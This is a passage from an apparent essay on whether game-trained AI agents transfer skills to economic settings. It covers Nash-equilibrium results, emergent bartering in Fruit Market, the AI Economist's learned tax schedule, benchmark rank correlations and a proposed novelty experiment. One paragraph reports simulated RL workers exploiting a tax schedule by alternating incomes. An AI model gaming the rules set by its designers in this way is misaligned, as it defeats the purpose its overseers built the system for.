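They then had the model play ten short games against itself, 20 times each, and counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium. The average rose from 59% to 69%. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise, since its standard error is about 4 points if the trials are independent. But two of the ten games account for nearly three-quarters of it. In the game most like a market, a contest between two firms, the count fell from 3 in 20 to 2 in 20.

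Recon also played ten different games against GPT-4o-mini, and its average win rate rose from 49% to 56%. With ten trials per game, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance could explain this gain.

An agent can reach an equilibrium without doing well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, and Recon betrayed every time. Two sellers with the same habit would compete their prices down, which would benefit customers but reduce the owners' profits. The measure also can't detect a novel strategy, because it counts agreement with solutions theorists have already worked out.

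Recon's results suggest that economics problems and strategic games draw on some of the same skills, such as predicting what another player will do. They don't show that practice at games would improve economic decisions. Training on economics may help with games, but that is only weak evidence that the reverse is true.

### Agents that had to learn to trade

The studies discussed so far test whether a model trained on games can apply what it learned to economic decisions. Researchers have also placed game-style reinforcement learning agents directly in simulated economies, which tests whether the training method works in economic settings.

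In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built a world called Fruit Market, where agents with different tastes and abilities grow, swap and eat fruit. The agents started out knowing nothing about trade but learned to produce and exchange fruit. When supply or demand changed, their prices mostly moved as textbooks predict. Where regions had different prices, some agents became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive.

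This is a clear case of rediscovery, since the agents had not read about merchants. The researchers explain that the behaviour is hard to learn because RL strengthens what an agent already does occasionally, so it has trouble with a long sequence that never happens by chance. If an agent chooses at random among ten actions 10% of the time, the chance that it takes a particular unfavoured action is 1%, and the chance that it takes a particular sequence of five such actions is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion.

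A market can help an agent find new strategies sooner. Once prices differ between two places, an agent that happens to carry fruit between them earns more immediately and can improve from there. Johanson and colleagues call this exploring by exploitation. This gives some reason to expect economic settings to encourage new strategies, since every change by one agent can create an opportunity for another.

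But the designers also made trade easier to discover. They gave the agents actions for making offers and a rule for matching them, so the agents had to learn when to trade but didn't have to invent a way to exchange goods. In ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system at a time), the researchers varied the penalties for hunger and movement, the agents' neural network and the trading actions. In one version, agents dropped or gave away goods instead of making formal offers. These choices could help trade emerge or hold it back, so the agents' becoming merchants depended partly on the designers' knowledge of economics.

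For economic modelling, Johanson and colleagues point to the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce presented in 2020. Its agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, while another learning agent sets income tax rates. Zheng and colleagues scored each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than taxes based on the Saez framework, a leading economic theory. The learned schedule was partly progressive and partly regressive. It had a higher top rate than the Saez taxes and lower rates on incomes just below the top.

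The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which works when the rate falls as income rises. If the rate is 40% on the first $100 and 20% above that, a worker who earns $100 in each of two years pays $80 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and $200 in the second pays $60. Accountants already know how to shift income between years, so this was another rediscovery, and probably an exploit from the tax planner's standpoint.

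The tax schedule is a better candidate for novelty because it differed from the standard systems the researchers compared it with. But it was effective in a simulated world with a handful of agents whose preferences the designers had chosen. When people played a version of the game, the learned taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes on the combined score. A government would also have to consider factors the simulation left out, such as emigration and elections.

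### Do the best game players run the best businesses?

Another approach is to compare how models rank on games and on business benchmarks. Kaggle's Game Arena has language models play one another at games such as chess, and ARC-AGI-3 tests them on unfamiliar games without instructions. If the models that do well on these games also do well on business benchmarks, games might be a useful guide to performance in economic settings.

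The benchmarks have too few models in common for a useful rank correlation. With five shared models, a standard test would find a significant correlation only if both benchmarks ranked them in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order. With ten, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.65.

The business rankings are also imprecise. In the Andon Labs vending-machine ranking from September 2026, the reported ranges for second to fifth place all overlap. That ranking puts Claude Opus 4.7 above GPT-5.6 Sol, but in CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, Sol's best run earned more than a hundred times as much as Opus 4.7's. A game benchmark can't match both rankings.

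*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) also reports a surprising ranking, from a test that put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances. The best was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, which scored $78.8 million. Five of the others went bankrupt in every trial. Two experienced finance professionals survived every trial and scored $152.2 million, so the AI ranking may mostly reflect which models avoided bankruptcy.

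Even a strong correlation between scores on game and economic benchmarks would be weak evidence of carry-over, because general ability would also produce one. A model that reads carefully, remembers what it has done and avoids arithmetic mistakes will tend to do well at both poker and purchasing. Suppose each benchmark score has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, and nothing else links them. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if none of the models has trained on a game. A company could use the correlation to choose a model, but a developer couldn't conclude from it that adding games to the training would help.

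### How to test for novelty

An experiment on carry-over should start with identical copies of one model and train them differently:

- The first group gets no extra training.
- The second plays games against itself.
- The third works on maths and logic problems for the same amount of computing.
- The fourth practises in simulated markets.

Comparing the second group with the third would show whether games add anything beyond extra practice at reasoning. The fourth would show whether direct practice works better.

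All four groups would then run companies in a new fictional market with unfamiliar rules, where a model could apply general business knowledge but couldn't recall a published solution. Existing tests are less suitable. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), for example, includes the beer game, which measures performance well, but a model's training data may include decades of advice on how to play it.

Before the models start, specialists would get the same rules as the models and several days to write down every strategy they would recommend. A model's strategy would count as novel if it raised profits in new runs, no specialist had listed it, and the market's designers accepted it as legitimate. Researchers would also need to train rivals to exploit weaknesses in the strategy, as others did with KataGo.

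If untrained copies found a novel strategy in 5% of runs and game training raised that to 10%, the researchers would need about 430 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to train several copies in each group, because 430 runs of a single copy might only show that its training had gone unusually well.
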